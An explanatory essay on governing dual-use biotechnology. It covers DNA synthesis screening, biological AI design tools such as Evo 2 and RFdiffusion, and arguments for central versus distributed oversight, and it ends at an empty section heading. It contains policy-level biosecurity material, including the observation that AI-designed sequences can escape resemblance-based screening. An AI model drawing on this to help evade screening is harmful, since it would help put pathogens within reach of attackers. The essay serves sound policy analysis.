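# Top-Down and Distributed Approaches to Governing Dual-Use Biotechnology and AI Design Tools

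## How DNA is made to order, and what biological design tools do

Dual-use biotechnology covers research and tools that serve legitimate purposes but could also cause serious harm. Two such tools have become cheap and widely available within a generation. Synthetic nucleic acids are DNA or RNA made to order from a digital sequence. A researcher uploads the sequence as a string of letters, and a company, known as a provider, ships back the molecule. Biological AI models, also called biological design tools, are trained on biological data and predict or design proteins, genomes or their effects. Laboratories use both tools to develop vaccines, diagnostics and cancer treatments, but someone trying to build a pathogen could also use them.

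Governments, companies and scientists disagree about who should set and enforce the safeguards. Under central coordination, one public authority sets the standard, checks compliance and enforces it. Under distributed governance, companies, scientists, institutions and funders set and apply their own safeguards, alone or by agreement. In mixed arrangements, government imposes a duty to screen and tests compliance, while private or non-profit bodies do the screening.

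### From a digital sequence to a tube of DNA

A laboratory developing a vaccine may need the gene for one protein on the surface of a virus. The gene's sequence is written in four letters, A, C, G and T, and the laboratory can usually copy it from a public database. Nobody there has to handle the virus itself. The laboratory then sends the sequence to a DNA synthesis provider.

*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (Rose, Alexanian and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual workflow. When a laboratory opens an account, the provider verifies the customer's identity and basic legitimacy. When an order arrives, the provider checks the shipping address and payment method. These checks are called customer screening, or know-your-customer in banking. The provider also carries out sequence screening, in which software compares the order with known sequences of concern, meaning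 stretches of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. If the software flags a match, a person asks the customer what the material is for, then releases or refuses the order. *Screening State of Play*, which drew on 18 interviews with providers and others in the field, describes much the same routine. Some providers run the two checks in parallel, while others vet the customer before accepting an order.

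Most sequence screening uses a "best match" method. The software finds the known sequence most similar to each stretch of the order, and flags the order if that sequence belongs to a controlled pathogen or toxin. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the first US government guidance, drafted in 2009, advised companies to check both strands of the DNA and the proteins it could encode. Checking the proteins matters because many different DNA sequences can encode the same one.

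A match is weak evidence of bad intent. Dangerous microbes carry many genes for routine cell functions, and the vaccine laboratory in the example has a good reason to order a piece of a virus. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* notes that legitimate research often needs sequences from dangerous pathogens. Sequence screening alone therefore cannot show whether a customer means harm. Its main use is to identify the few orders whose customers deserve closer scrutiny.

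*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares four sets of rules and guidance on customer screening from 2024: one American, one British, one from the industry's consortium and one from the standards body ISO. All four call for tiered checks. Every customer gives a name, an organisation and contact details. A customer who orders a sequence of concern must also show that they are a legitimate user with a legitimate use for that sequence. Publications, a grant, a government permit or a biosafety officer's signature can serve as evidence.

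Screening DNA orders requires a good deal of judgement. Providers told Carter and her co-authors that customers often describe their intended use only as "research purposes". An email address that does not belong to a university may be a warning sign, but researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal addresses even when they work at well-established universities. Flagged sequences can also be hard to assess, because an expert on one pathogen may know little about another. At one workshop, a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering tried to assess a batch of flagged sequences from several organisms and came away with "new appreciation for the other side".

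After clearing the order, the provider makes the DNA. The standard commercial method, which *Nucleic acid joining enzymes* describes, adds one nucleotide (one letter) at a time to a strand fixed to a solid support, and works only up to about 200 letters. To make a whole gene, providers use enzymes to join short strands, called oligonucleotides or oligos. Genes of several thousand letters are now routine, although *The Influence of the Capping Step During Solid-Phase Phosphoramidite Synthesis of Oligonucleotides* notes that correcting the errors in them still takes time and money. Newer methods, reviewed in *Applications of synthetic biology in biomedicine*, use enzymes to build the strands themselves and avoid some of the losses that limit strand length.

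The provider then mails the finished DNA. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a field guide by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. A laboratory can also buy a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA on site. No provider sees the sequences it makes, so any check has to happen in the machine or when it is sold.

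### The poliovirus synthesis of 2002

Much of the urgency behind screening comes from an experiment, published in 2002, in which Cello, Paul and Wimmer of the State University of New York at Stony Brook synthesised a working poliovirus. The synthetic virus killed human cells in culture and paralysed or killed mice.

As Epstein and colleagues recount, Vincent Racaniello and David Baltimore had already shown in 1981 that DNA copied from poliovirus could make mammalian cells produce the virus. They had started from the virus itself, whereas the Stony Brook group started from sequence data and short strands of commercially available DNA. Wimmer told the *New York Times* that the study was meant to warn that terrorists could make biological weapons without first obtaining the natural pathogen. Several companies later began screening their orders voluntarily, and in 2009 five of them founded the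 International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common protocol.

IFP estimates that the 2002 synthesis cost $300,000 and that the same genetic material would cost under $1,000 today. The second figure covers only the DNA, not the laboratory or the skill needed to use it.

However, IFP acknowledges in its guide that there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon. The attacks Wheeler lists in *Responsible AI in biotechnology* used older methods. A religious commune contaminated salad bars in Oregon with *Salmonella* in 1984, sickening 751 people, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five. Attackers have mostly used natural microbes or slightly modified ones. The argument for safeguards therefore rests on what cheaper DNA and better software will make possible, and people can reasonably disagree about how soon that will happen.

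The risk depends heavily on how far a lack of laboratory skill still holds attackers back. In a randomised trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that modelled parts of making a virus from its sequence. Access to the chatbots of mid-2025 did not significantly improve their ability to complete the tasks, though it brought modest gains on intermediate steps. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, discuss this result alongside a later analysis, according to which such studies understate the risk. Sentinel Bio, which helped fund the trial, would bet that it is the last null result of its kind. The trial provides evidence about novices using models that are now well over a year old, but little about trained biologists.

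### What biological AI models do

Some biological AI models, of which AlphaFold is the best known, predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. The shape explains much of how the protein works. Other models design new proteins. With RFdiffusion, a researcher specifies what a protein should do, such as attach to a given target, and the model generates structures that might do it. ESM3, another design model, produced a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the nearest known one. Design models are attractive for medicine because a drug is often a molecule that attaches to the right target, and these models can propose candidates that no one has found in nature.

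A third group of tools works on DNA itself. Evo 2 was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA from every domain of life, much as a chatbot is trained on text. It can estimate the effect of a mutation or write a long new sequence. Researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting phages were viable in the laboratory.

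That result is still well short of a designed human pathogen. In their review, Chan and colleagues distinguish several achievements: predicting a structure, improving an existing sequence, designing a protein, writing a genome, building a viable organism and, last, building one with hazardous properties. A novel sequence is not necessarily harmful, and no published study describes an AI-designed human pathogen that has been validated in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues nonetheless judge that the barriers between designing something and physically making it are shrinking.

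These models differ from general chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude in ways that matter for governance, including the kind of risk they pose. According to GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, chatbots may lower the skill needed for misuse, while some biological tools could advance the scientific frontier and make deadlier attacks possible.

Biological design tools are also far cheaper to train than chatbots. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Langenkamp and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of training RoseTTAFold, a popular protein-folding model, at about $10,000. GPT-4, then the leading chatbot, reportedly cost about $63 million. Both figures are from 2023 and biological models have grown since, but the gap was several thousandfold, so they could grow a great deal and still cost less to train than GPT-4 did. Rules for chatbots often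 apply only above some threshold of computing power, on the theory that more computing power means more capability and therefore more risk. A model that costs $10,000 to train would fall far below any such threshold. GovAI considers it an open question how well computing power predicts the capabilities of biological tools.

Because these tools are cheap to build, many groups develop them. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, and Moulange and colleagues observe that many come from academic laboratories and start-ups. A regulator can reach the makers of the leading chatbots by contacting a handful of companies, but there may be hundreds of developers of biological tools, many with no security staff.

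How open the tools are depends on what is counted. The same survey found that, of 57 state-of-the-art tools it examined closely, 82.5% had at least one open-source component; of those it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* gives lower figures for its own database: about 58% of models come with open code for running them, 46% with their training data and 23% with open weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and once they are public anyone can run or retrain the model. Withholding them is only a modest obstacle where the code and data are public and training is cheap.

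A chatbot's developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests and can filter its inputs and outputs. A protein model takes in a sequence or a shape and returns another, so there is no conversation that might reveal the user's purpose. Epoch AI found that biological models with any safeguards rarely filter requests at the time of use, and more often rely on changes made during or after training.

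General models and specialist tools are less distinct than they were, because general models now operate specialist tools for users. Chan and colleagues report that Claude autonomously designed new protein binders and that laboratory tests then validated them.

### Three places for a safeguard

Someone could intervene at three points between an idea and a physical molecule: the training data, access to the model, and DNA synthesis.

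One reason to control training data is that AI keeps getting easier to obtain, whereas biological data remain expensive to produce and require expertise. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) therefore proposes restricting the small share of data most useful for misuse and leaving the vast majority open. Some developers already exclude such data voluntarily. The makers of Evo 2, for example, left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. Other researchers later recovered a modest part of the missing capability, which suggests that filtering makes misuse harder without ruling it out.

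Under managed access, a developer gives a tool only to verified users, with stricter checks for riskier tools. This works as long as the developer keeps the model's weights private. Once the weights are published, the developer can't in practice take them back. But scientists have good reasons to publish, since open models let others reproduce and verify their work.

Synthesis is the last of the three and has the most support. Every digital design has to become a molecule before it can infect anything, whichever model produced it, and a person who used no AI still has to order the DNA. IFP compared synthesis with more than 200 other possible points of intervention, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising. Orders for pipettes and DNA both identify the customer, but only the DNA order shows what the customer wants to make. Sentinel Bio's support is to be expected because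 it funds work on screening, but Chan and colleagues also call synthesis the natural place for a safeguard. They worry, however, that AI can produce sequences that work like a known hazard without closely resembling it, and most screening software looks for resemblance.

### The four jobs of governance

Providers and governments already share the work of governing DNA synthesis. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* explains that providers detect suspicious orders, refuse them and sometimes report them, while governments investigate the people behind the orders and decide what the law requires of providers. The table divides the work further into four jobs and shows what each looks like when it is centralised and when it is distributed. A red-team test, in the third row, is an authorised trial in which testers pose as a bad actor to see whether a safeguard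 works.

| Job | Central form | Distributed form |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | A public authority decides which sequences, customers or models need a check | An industry group, or each company, decides for itself |
| Running the safeguard | One body screens all orders or users | Each provider or developer screens its own |
| Checking it | A public body inspects or runs red-team tests | Companies vouch for themselves or hire an auditor |
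| Enforcing it | Government imposes fines or withdraws funding | A consortium expels a member, or customers buy elsewhere |

A choice in one row does not dictate the choice in another. American policy, for example, has moved one job at a time. In 2010 the health department wrote a voluntary standard, which left the other three jobs to the companies. A 2024 framework added enforcement by requiring federally funded researchers to buy from providers that screen, but it let providers vouch for their own screening. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy that replaced it in November 2026 gives the job of checking providers' screening to a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Suppliers and separate screening services still do the screening.

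A private group can also write the standard that a government then enforces. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a voluntary body of providers, toolmakers and scientists, has categorised more than 1.1 million sequences and hopes that regulators will adopt the result. A central body can run the safeguard instead. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed a clearinghouse that would investigate suspicious matches and look for related orders placed with other companies.

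The work of defining dangerous capabilities in biological AI models is still largely undone. Moulange and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the field needed a precise definition of a design tool "of concern". Three years later, Chan and colleagues find that developers and policymakers have not yet defined the most dangerous capabilities clearly or applied definitions consistently. Developers who filter training data today set their own rules, and an outside auditor would have no agreed standard to test those rules against.

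## The case for central coordination

Advocates of central coordination draw mostly on the example of DNA synthesis, where screening already exists and the dispute is over who should ensure it happens. They make two demands. The first is a law requiring every company that sells synthetic DNA to screen its orders. The second, which is much stronger, is a single public authority for biosecurity. A country could require screening without creating such an authority, and many people who want the requirement have not asked for one.

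### Early proposals to license synthesis

The idea is more than twenty years old. George Church proposed the clearinghouse for suspicious orders in 2004 and went further in *Risks and Rewards of Synthetic Biology* (2005), a set of slides for the US government's biosecurity advisory board. He proposed monitoring oligo synthesis by extending existing controls on drugs, dangerous pathogens and genetically engineered DNA. He also called for licences along the whole supply chain, from the raw chemicals and machines to the finished genes and the software for ordering them. Church noted that few companies then sold the chemicals, machines or DNA, and promised "min research impact, max surveillance".

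*Synthetic Genomics* (Garfinkel, Endy and colleagues, 2007) set out 17 options for governance after a 20-month study, but recommended none of them. The lightest option for companies was a duty to keep records of customers and orders. The strictest combined compulsory screening, using government-approved software, with a biosafety officer's confirmation that each customer was a legitimate user. The report rated this combination the most effective way to keep DNA from an attacker, and probably the most expensive. For synthesis machines, the options ranged from registration to a licence that the owner would also need in order to buy chemicals.

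Under compulsory screening, a central agency would have had to compile the list of dangerous sequences, certify the software, make random checks on companies and take their calls about suspicious orders. Fifteen years later, *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from EBRC, a consortium of engineering biologists, found that several of the options were still relevant, including licences for benchtop machines, though nobody had yet settled who would issue them.

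In January 2024, Church returned to the subject in an editorial with the protein designer David Baker. According to the Institute for Protein Design's *David Baker and George Church call for enhanced controls on DNA synthesis* (2024), the editorial followed an October 2023 summit on AI and protein design, where scientists and companies met American and British government officials. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), whose eleven commissioners included four sitting members of Congress, was also working on the problem by then. NSCEB's *Strengthening Gene Synthesis Security* (2024), a staff paper, considered standards that would require more than a company's own word, with a role for a federal agency or another designated body. In its final report of April 2025, the Commission went beyond the earlier proposal to license a machine and unanimously recommended a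 consolidated government capability for overseeing biotechnology, something close to a new institution.

### Screening as a public good

Screening is a good example of what economists call a public good, something people benefit from whether or not they have paid for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider can spend $2 million a year on screening and thereby avert an expected public loss of $10 million. An expected loss is the damage multiplied by its probability, so this could be a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a catastrophe costing $10 billion. The provider is only a small part of the public, so it would bear $100,000 of the expected loss, and everyone else would bear the other $9.9 million.

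Screening produces a net gain of 8 for society (10 − 2 = 8) but a net loss of 1.9 for the provider (0.1 − 2 = −1.9), so a provider that considers only its own gains and losses will not screen.

A voluntary agreement does not remove the difficulty. Imagine 50 identical providers. Screening costs each of them 2, and each provider that doesn't screen adds 0.1 to the expected losses of all 50, including itself. If all 50 screen, each spends 2 and avoids a loss of 50 × 0.1 = 5, for a net gain of 3. But a provider that quietly drops out saves 2 and adds only 0.1 to its own expected losses, so it gains 1.9 whatever the other 49 do. A legal duty to screen removes this incentive once the expected penalty for dropping out exceeds 1.9.

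*Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites a UK-focused analysis in which every £1 spent on screening yields about £3.50 in security benefits, and the group's staff expect something similar in the United States. That is roughly comparable to the 5 to 1 ratio in the invented example. However, any such figure depends on a guess about how likely an attack is, because there has been no known attack with synthetic DNA on which to base an estimate.

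The arithmetic also implies that no company would screen voluntarily, but providers have done so for years. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* (Franz, 2026) gives the likely reason: providers believe that their long-term success depends on public trust and on preventing misuse that would bring harsh regulation. A large, well-known provider may therefore have a private stake far above 0.1. If that stake exceeds 2, the provider will screen without any law. The public-good argument better explains why some companies don't screen than why others do.

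A deeper difficulty is that somebody in government has to estimate the 10. If the true figure is 1, a mandate makes 50 providers spend 2 each to avert a loss of 1 each, and society is worse off by 50. Without the mandate, a few cautious companies would have made that mistake and the rest would have avoided it. Something similar happened after the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists discussed the safety of genetic engineering. Laboratories worked under restrictions, many of which proved stricter than necessary, according to Garfinkel and colleagues. Asilomar was an exercise in self-governance, so the episode is a warning about uniform rules rather than about governments in particular. The rule-makers also relaxed the restrictions repeatedly over the following thirty years, which is mildly encouraging.

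### Careful firms and careless competitors

Companies that skip screening can charge less than those that pay for it. Franz blames the lack of standard requirements for this uneven playing field between careful companies and less conscientious competitors. IFP expects the problem to get worse as DNA gets cheaper. If screening costs $2 an order (another invented figure), it adds 2% to the cost of DNA that costs $100 to make. If the DNA costs only $10 to make, screening adds 20%, which is enough for customers to begin to notice.

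A mandate would make every seller pay for screening. Franz would apply it to all providers that serve American customers, including Chinese providers, so a company unwilling to screen would lose access to the world's largest market. This helps explain why DNA companies have asked to be regulated. Some fear that large firms would use such rules to burden smaller rivals, though ARI argues that uniform standards would work against this.

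So far, careful companies have fared better in the market than this argument implies. In 2007 Garfinkel and colleagues found that several firms were already screening and remained competitive. Franz, who argues for a mandate, observes that the American companies that lead on security also have the largest market shares. ARI reports that free, open-source screening tools have greatly reduced the cost of compliance. These tools make a mandate less expensive to comply with, but they also reduce what a careless company gains by not screening. The argument is best read as a forecast, and a plausible one, about a market in which DNA costs far less than it does now.

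The mandate might also move the problem abroad. NSCEB's *Gene Synthesis Security* (2024), another staff paper, warns that an American law on its own could drive customers and providers to countries without screening rules. Franz's proposal deals with foreign companies that sell to Americans, but it would not directly affect a buyer in another country who orders from a provider there.

Even within one country, a screening mandate equalises costs only up to the standard that officials choose. If that standard is below the best current practice, a company that does more is still at a disadvantage, and a company that does the minimum can advertise itself as compliant. The mandate therefore levels competition only if officials know what good screening looks like.

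### What only a state can do

A provider that distrusts a customer can refuse the order, but it can't search the customer's laboratory, compel another company to hand over its records, or find out that an intelligence service has been watching the customer. In April 2024, the NSCEB staff pointed out that no US law required a provider to do anything on receiving a worrying order. Federal guidance suggested refusing the order and telling the FBI.

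Garfinkel and colleagues argue that scientists can govern themselves through shared norms, but that terrorists by definition do not accept those norms. The state can add legal controls, and they compare two of these. Registration requires the owner of a synthesis machine to tell the government about it, while licensing lets the government refuse an applicant if it has intelligence that the applicant means harm. Either system would also make it an offence to keep an undeclared machine, so prosecutors could act without proving that the owner was planning an attack. If an attack did happen, investigators could compare the pathogen's sequence with the orders that companies had kept on file.

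The United States already does something like this for a short list of dangerous pathogens and toxins through the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run together. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* describes how the programme inspects laboratories and investigates breaches, while the FBI vets everyone who works with the listed agents for security risks. By the time of a 2007 study, the CDC had received requests to approve 14,724 people and had turned down 107, one of them on suspicion of involvement with a terrorist organisation. The value of that one refusal depends on what the person intended, and there is no way of knowing how many others never applied because they expected to be refused.

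These powers are of little use to officials who lack the knowledge to direct them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, lists technical expertise among five elements of effective oversight, alongside independence, the ability to carry out reviews, transparency and the authority to enforce. Building expertise takes longer than granting authority by statute, and the government is short of some kinds of expertise. NSCEB's *Additional Considerations* (2025) reports that the Department of Agriculture had one person to coordinate biotechnology across the entire department. Although this figure concerns coordination rather than the number of scientists, it is still worrying.

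The early history of screening shows how a central mistake can spread. The first screening programs compared orders with the Select Agent list, which officials had written to control physical access to pathogens. Garfinkel and colleagues considered the list a poor basis for screening because it covered routine genes that harmless organisms share and missed some genes that should have been checked. Every company that relied on the list had these same problems. If ten companies had each written their own list, a gap in one would have affected only that company's customers.

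Supporters of a central standard point out that an attacker can choose where to shop. Ten different lists may share fewer errors, but the attacker only has to get past the weakest one. Separate private lists are therefore likely to fail somewhere at any given time, although a bad central list fails everywhere at once. Which is worse depends on how bad the central list is and how quickly its maintainers correct it.

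Even well-informed officials would achieve only limited security through licensing and screening. Garfinkel and colleagues rated registering and licensing machines as only minimally to somewhat effective for security. The NSCEB staff expected screening to catch mainly accidental orders and unsophisticated attackers, and doubted that any system would stop a sophisticated attacker.

### The open letter of June 2026

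By mid-2026, people who agree on little else supported a legal duty to screen orders of synthetic nucleic acids and the machines that make them. On June 3, two think tanks, IFP and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), released an open letter to American legislators, which GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reprints. The signatories asked Congress to make this screening compulsory by passing a law in its current session. Providers and manufacturers would have to screen sequences and customers, and keep records of what they made and for whom. The signatories also invited states to consider their own requirements, based on existing federal and industry guidelines.

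FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists all the signatories. They include Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. The chief executives of two DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, also signed, as did James Diggans, who chairs the board of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. The scientists who signed include David Baker, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman and Drew Endy, a co-author of the 2007 study that deliberately made no recommendations.

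The signatories' main reason for urgency is AI. They write that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in their own specialities. They concede that the evidence about present-day threats is "genuinely mixed", but see a real possibility that lack of knowledge will hold attackers back less and less. They add that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI, a claim supported by the signature of Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*. They also argue that record-keeping would let investigators trace a threat that had passed the initial screening, and that knowing this might deter people from trying. Christine Wormuth, a former Secretary of the Army who now heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), signed because voluntary measures "can leave dangerous gaps", and sees screening as one of several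 layers of defence.

The breadth of support is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the signatories would gain from the law. Careful DNA companies would no longer have to compete with careless ones, and the heads of AI companies endorsed a safeguard that other companies would operate and pay for. They may still be right, and many signatories have no obvious commercial stake. But the signatories agreed only on a modest proposal, to require by law what the larger providers already do, and did not request a new agency.

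### The demand for a single authority

NTI's *Risky Business* asks Congress both to create a national agency for biotechnology governance and, separately, to establish enforceable standards for DNA screening. The Cotton-Klobuchar bill, introduced in the Senate in 2026, would make screening mandatory but ask the White House only for a plan to consolidate oversight.

Gillum, Moritz and Koblentz (2024) offer the most detailed design in *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States*. Their agency would oversee life sciences research regardless of who funded it. It would run the Select Agent Program, enforce DNA screening, set laboratory safety standards, investigate accidents and take over the rules on laboratory animals.

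The argument for central coordination is that the present arrangement leaves gaps between agencies. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, lists what four existing regimes miss, and a hypothetical case shows how one project could fall outside all four. A start-up with private investors uses a biological design tool to alter a virus that is on no official list. It does all the work in one American laboratory and hopes to make a vaccine.

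The NIH Guidelines, the National Institutes of Health's safety rules for work with engineered DNA, bind only institutions with federal funding, and the start-up has none. The Select Agent Program covers only listed pathogens. FAS worries that the list also leads researchers who are not using a listed agent to conclude that their work raises no security concerns. The Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports, but the start-up is not exporting anything. The American law that implements the Biological Weapons Convention focuses on states and on the intent to make weapons, so it leaves out civilian research of this kind. Even if every official involved did an excellent job, none of them would review the project.

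FAS calls this the streetlight effect, after the habit of searching where the light is good. Other researchers have found similar gaps. Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, reviewed the main federal oversight mechanisms and found that only the Select Agent Program applied to research without federal money. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) describes a mixture of law, guidance and self-governance with no overarching statute. Gillum and colleagues cite a case in Reedley, California, where officials discovered by luck an illegal biotech company that was storing human pathogens without proper precautions.

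Fragmentation also burdens honest researchers, who must work out which agency's rules apply to them. In *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology*, NSCEB criticizes "unwieldy bureaucratic processes", and Gillum and colleagues propose a one-stop shop for researchers and companies.

FAS goes further, claiming that the country would have had DNA screening within 18 months, instead of waiting two decades, if the White House had a single agency to hand new biological risks to. The 18-month figure is a guess, and FAS offers no comparable case to support it. FAS's paper also isn't independent support for the Commission's diagnosis, because its named contact, Sam Weiss Evans, was with the Commission in 2025.

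However, most of these gaps come from the wording of the rules rather than the number of agencies. The start-up escaped the NIH Guidelines because of a funding condition, and Congress could extend similar rules to private research without merging any agencies. A merged agency with the old powers would still overlook the start-up. Gillum and colleagues accept that the agency they propose would need new legal authority over the private sector. Batalis responds to the same fragmentation by asking for better coordination between agencies. FAS itself leaves open where in government the new capability should sit.

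A narrower argument for central coordination holds up better. Congress can close a gap only after somebody notices it, and no agency is currently responsible for looking for risks that fall outside every existing rule. This is a stronger reason to give an office that job, with enough staff and standing to be heard, than to give the same office control of everything else.

Concentrating control would also make mistakes more harmful. When several agencies look at a risk, one may catch what another has missed, and merging them would remove that check. To address this, FAS wants the new body to test each rule on a small scale before applying it widely, and to revise its rules the way programmers update software. Gillum and colleagues would keep compulsory rules for the most dangerous work and rely on guidance for the rest. They would also bar the agency from funding high-risk research, so that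 it never has to regulate its own projects. These precautions are sensible, but they depend on the agency being willing to admit that it was wrong.

The practical obstacles are also larger. Congress could require screening with one statute, but to build the agency that Gillum and colleagues describe, it would have to take programmes, staff and money from the CDC, the NIH, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Departments of Agriculture and Transportation. They expect that to be politically difficult, and the NSCEB, the commission that has pressed hardest for consolidation, said it would close in late 2026.

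## The case for distributed governance

A public authority has to learn about a new risk before it can write a rule about it. People who favour distributed governance think officials will usually learn late, and that the scientists, students and companies doing the work can notice trouble sooner and deal with it themselves. Most of them still want government involved, but they want most of the rules to come from the people who will have to follow them, with officials acting as partners more often than as enforcers.

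### A risk on nobody's list

In 2016 a team of students from Minnesota tried to make a gene drive for the International Genetically Engineered Machine (iGEM) competition, where teams build organisms out of standard genetic parts. A gene drive is a stretch of engineered DNA that passes to nearly all of an organism's offspring instead of the usual half, so it can spread through a wild population. Gene drives contain no pathogens or parts connected with virulence, so the usual control lists omit them. iGEM's rules didn't cover the students' components either.

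*Biology Without Borders* (Kuiken, 2020) describes how iGEM's safety committee, a group of volunteer experts from industry, universities and government, worked with the students, who got some of the components to work but not the drive itself. In the months after the competition, iGEM wrote what Kuiken calls the world's first policy on gene drives. A team that wants to work on one must now declare it, discuss the plan with international experts and convince the committee that nothing will leave the laboratory. iGEM shared its approach with regulators around the world, and it informed policy-making in several countries.

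Kuiken thinks that for this kind of governance to work, the people under the rules must accept them, and the people who write the rules must be able to change them quickly. iGEM can revise its rules every year, or mid-season if necessary. Kuiken expects a conventional regulator to find that difficult unless the law gives it that flexibility.

iGEM is a favourable case, though. In 2018 it had 340 teams from 42 countries, all of which wanted to compete, so the threat of disqualification carried weight. It bans the most dangerous microbes outright. One company screens the genetic parts in its registry, and another checks the safety forms that teams fill in. Someone planning an attack would hardly enter a student competition. Kuiken had also worked with iGEM and with amateur biologists for nearly a decade, and is a friendly witness.

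The students had thought about the wider effects of a gene drive, but they hadn't expected as much scrutiny as the committee gave them. The episode is good evidence for local review by knowledgeable people, but much weaker evidence for leaving researchers to judge their own projects.

### Governance as an experiment

In *Experimentation in Biosecurity Governance*, published in *Science* in 2020, Evans, Beal and colleagues make a more general version of the argument, pointing out that every set of rules rests on assumptions. Export controls, for example, make sense if science comes in separate items, such as an article or a specimen, that officials can stop at a border, and if the danger lies mostly abroad. They do little about a rogue employee in a domestic laboratory. The American rules on dual-use research rely on scientists to recognise security problems in their own work, although many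 have no training in this.

Nobody knows which of these assumptions are right, and it would be better to find out before a pandemic. Evans and colleagues therefore want the designers of each scheme to treat it as an experiment. The designers would write down what they expect it to achieve and why, collect evidence on whether it does, and share the results, including near misses. Different communities could test different assumptions at the same time. iGEM already does some of this. When its staff reviewed past cases, they found that comparing teams' sequences with known pathogens raised false alarms and missed some worrying projects, so iGEM began screening for what a sequence does.

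The FBI's work with amateur biologists is a less encouraging example. Around 2010, the Bureau's Biological Countermeasures Unit decided that dispersed science needed dispersed governance, and began building relationships with universities, companies and community laboratories. Edward You, the agent in charge, told audiences that the FBI was there to help. Evans and colleagues are sympathetic to the approach but note that the Bureau could have set measures of success from the start, such as structured feedback from the laboratories. Without them, it is hard to tell how much the programme improved security.

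Without a known attack to go by, nobody can rank schemes by the attacks they prevented, so researchers have to use substitute measures. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* describes one such measure, a test in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent the developers of several screening tools a set of sequences without the answers. Every tool caught more than 95% of the sequences of concern and classified more than 97% of all sequences correctly. When the tools disagreed, usually only one differed from the rest, because its developers had defined a sequence of concern differently or had used a different algorithm. Nobody could have seen these differences if only one tool had been in use.

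Independent developers made the comparison possible, but a federal agency had to carry it out. Having many schemes helps people learn only if someone collects the results, and organisations have good reasons not to share them voluntarily. Evans and colleagues list several: companies worry about competitors and their reputations, governments classify information, and describing a gap in a safeguard may help someone exploit it. In 2020 they found no capability anywhere for learning systematically from the schemes already running.

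The argument also doesn't settle who should hold authority. A national agency could run its own experiments, as the Federation of American Scientists hopes its proposed body would. Two of the paper's eighteen authors, Gillum and Moritz, later co-wrote the 2024 proposal for a single national agency, and Evans joined the NSCEB, which backed consolidation. They may have changed their minds, but the positions are compatible, since one can want a variety of rules, and an honest test of each, under almost any division of power.

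### Keeping work in view

Rob Carlson, a physicist who studies the biotechnology industry, made an early case for openness in a 2003 paper on the proliferation of biological technologies. He argued that when governments ban tools and information, they usually create a black market, which is hard to monitor and therefore hard to police. He expected an open research community to be better at tracking work in universities and garages, and at responding to a crisis. In *Tracking the spread of biological technologies* (2008), Carlson complained that most people calling for regulation had still not answered some basic questions: whether rules can slow an aggressor at all, whether they will reveal threats or obscure them, and whether they will hold back the research needed for countermeasures.

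Kuiken reports something similar on a small scale among patients and amateur inventors who develop their own treatments and devices. They describe a "chill factor", a reluctance to share their work for fear of regulators. The FBI's outreach, by contrast, built trust. Agents learned what a community biology laboratory looks like and how it differs from a methamphetamine laboratory, while members learned whom to call if they saw something suspicious. An American travel ban later prevented students from several countries, including Iran and Syria, from attending the iGEM event, which made such trust harder to build.

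It is almost impossible to measure how much work people hide because of restrictions. The argument that restrictions encourage secrecy is also stronger against some rules than others. An amateur who needs a licence for a machine may keep quiet about it. A duty to screen DNA orders gives legitimate scientists much less reason to hide their work, because they can still get the DNA after answering some questions. Carlson's 2008 questions are fair to ask of anyone proposing a ban, but they are a weaker objection to the screening mandate that Congress is considering.

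### Codes of conduct in community laboratories

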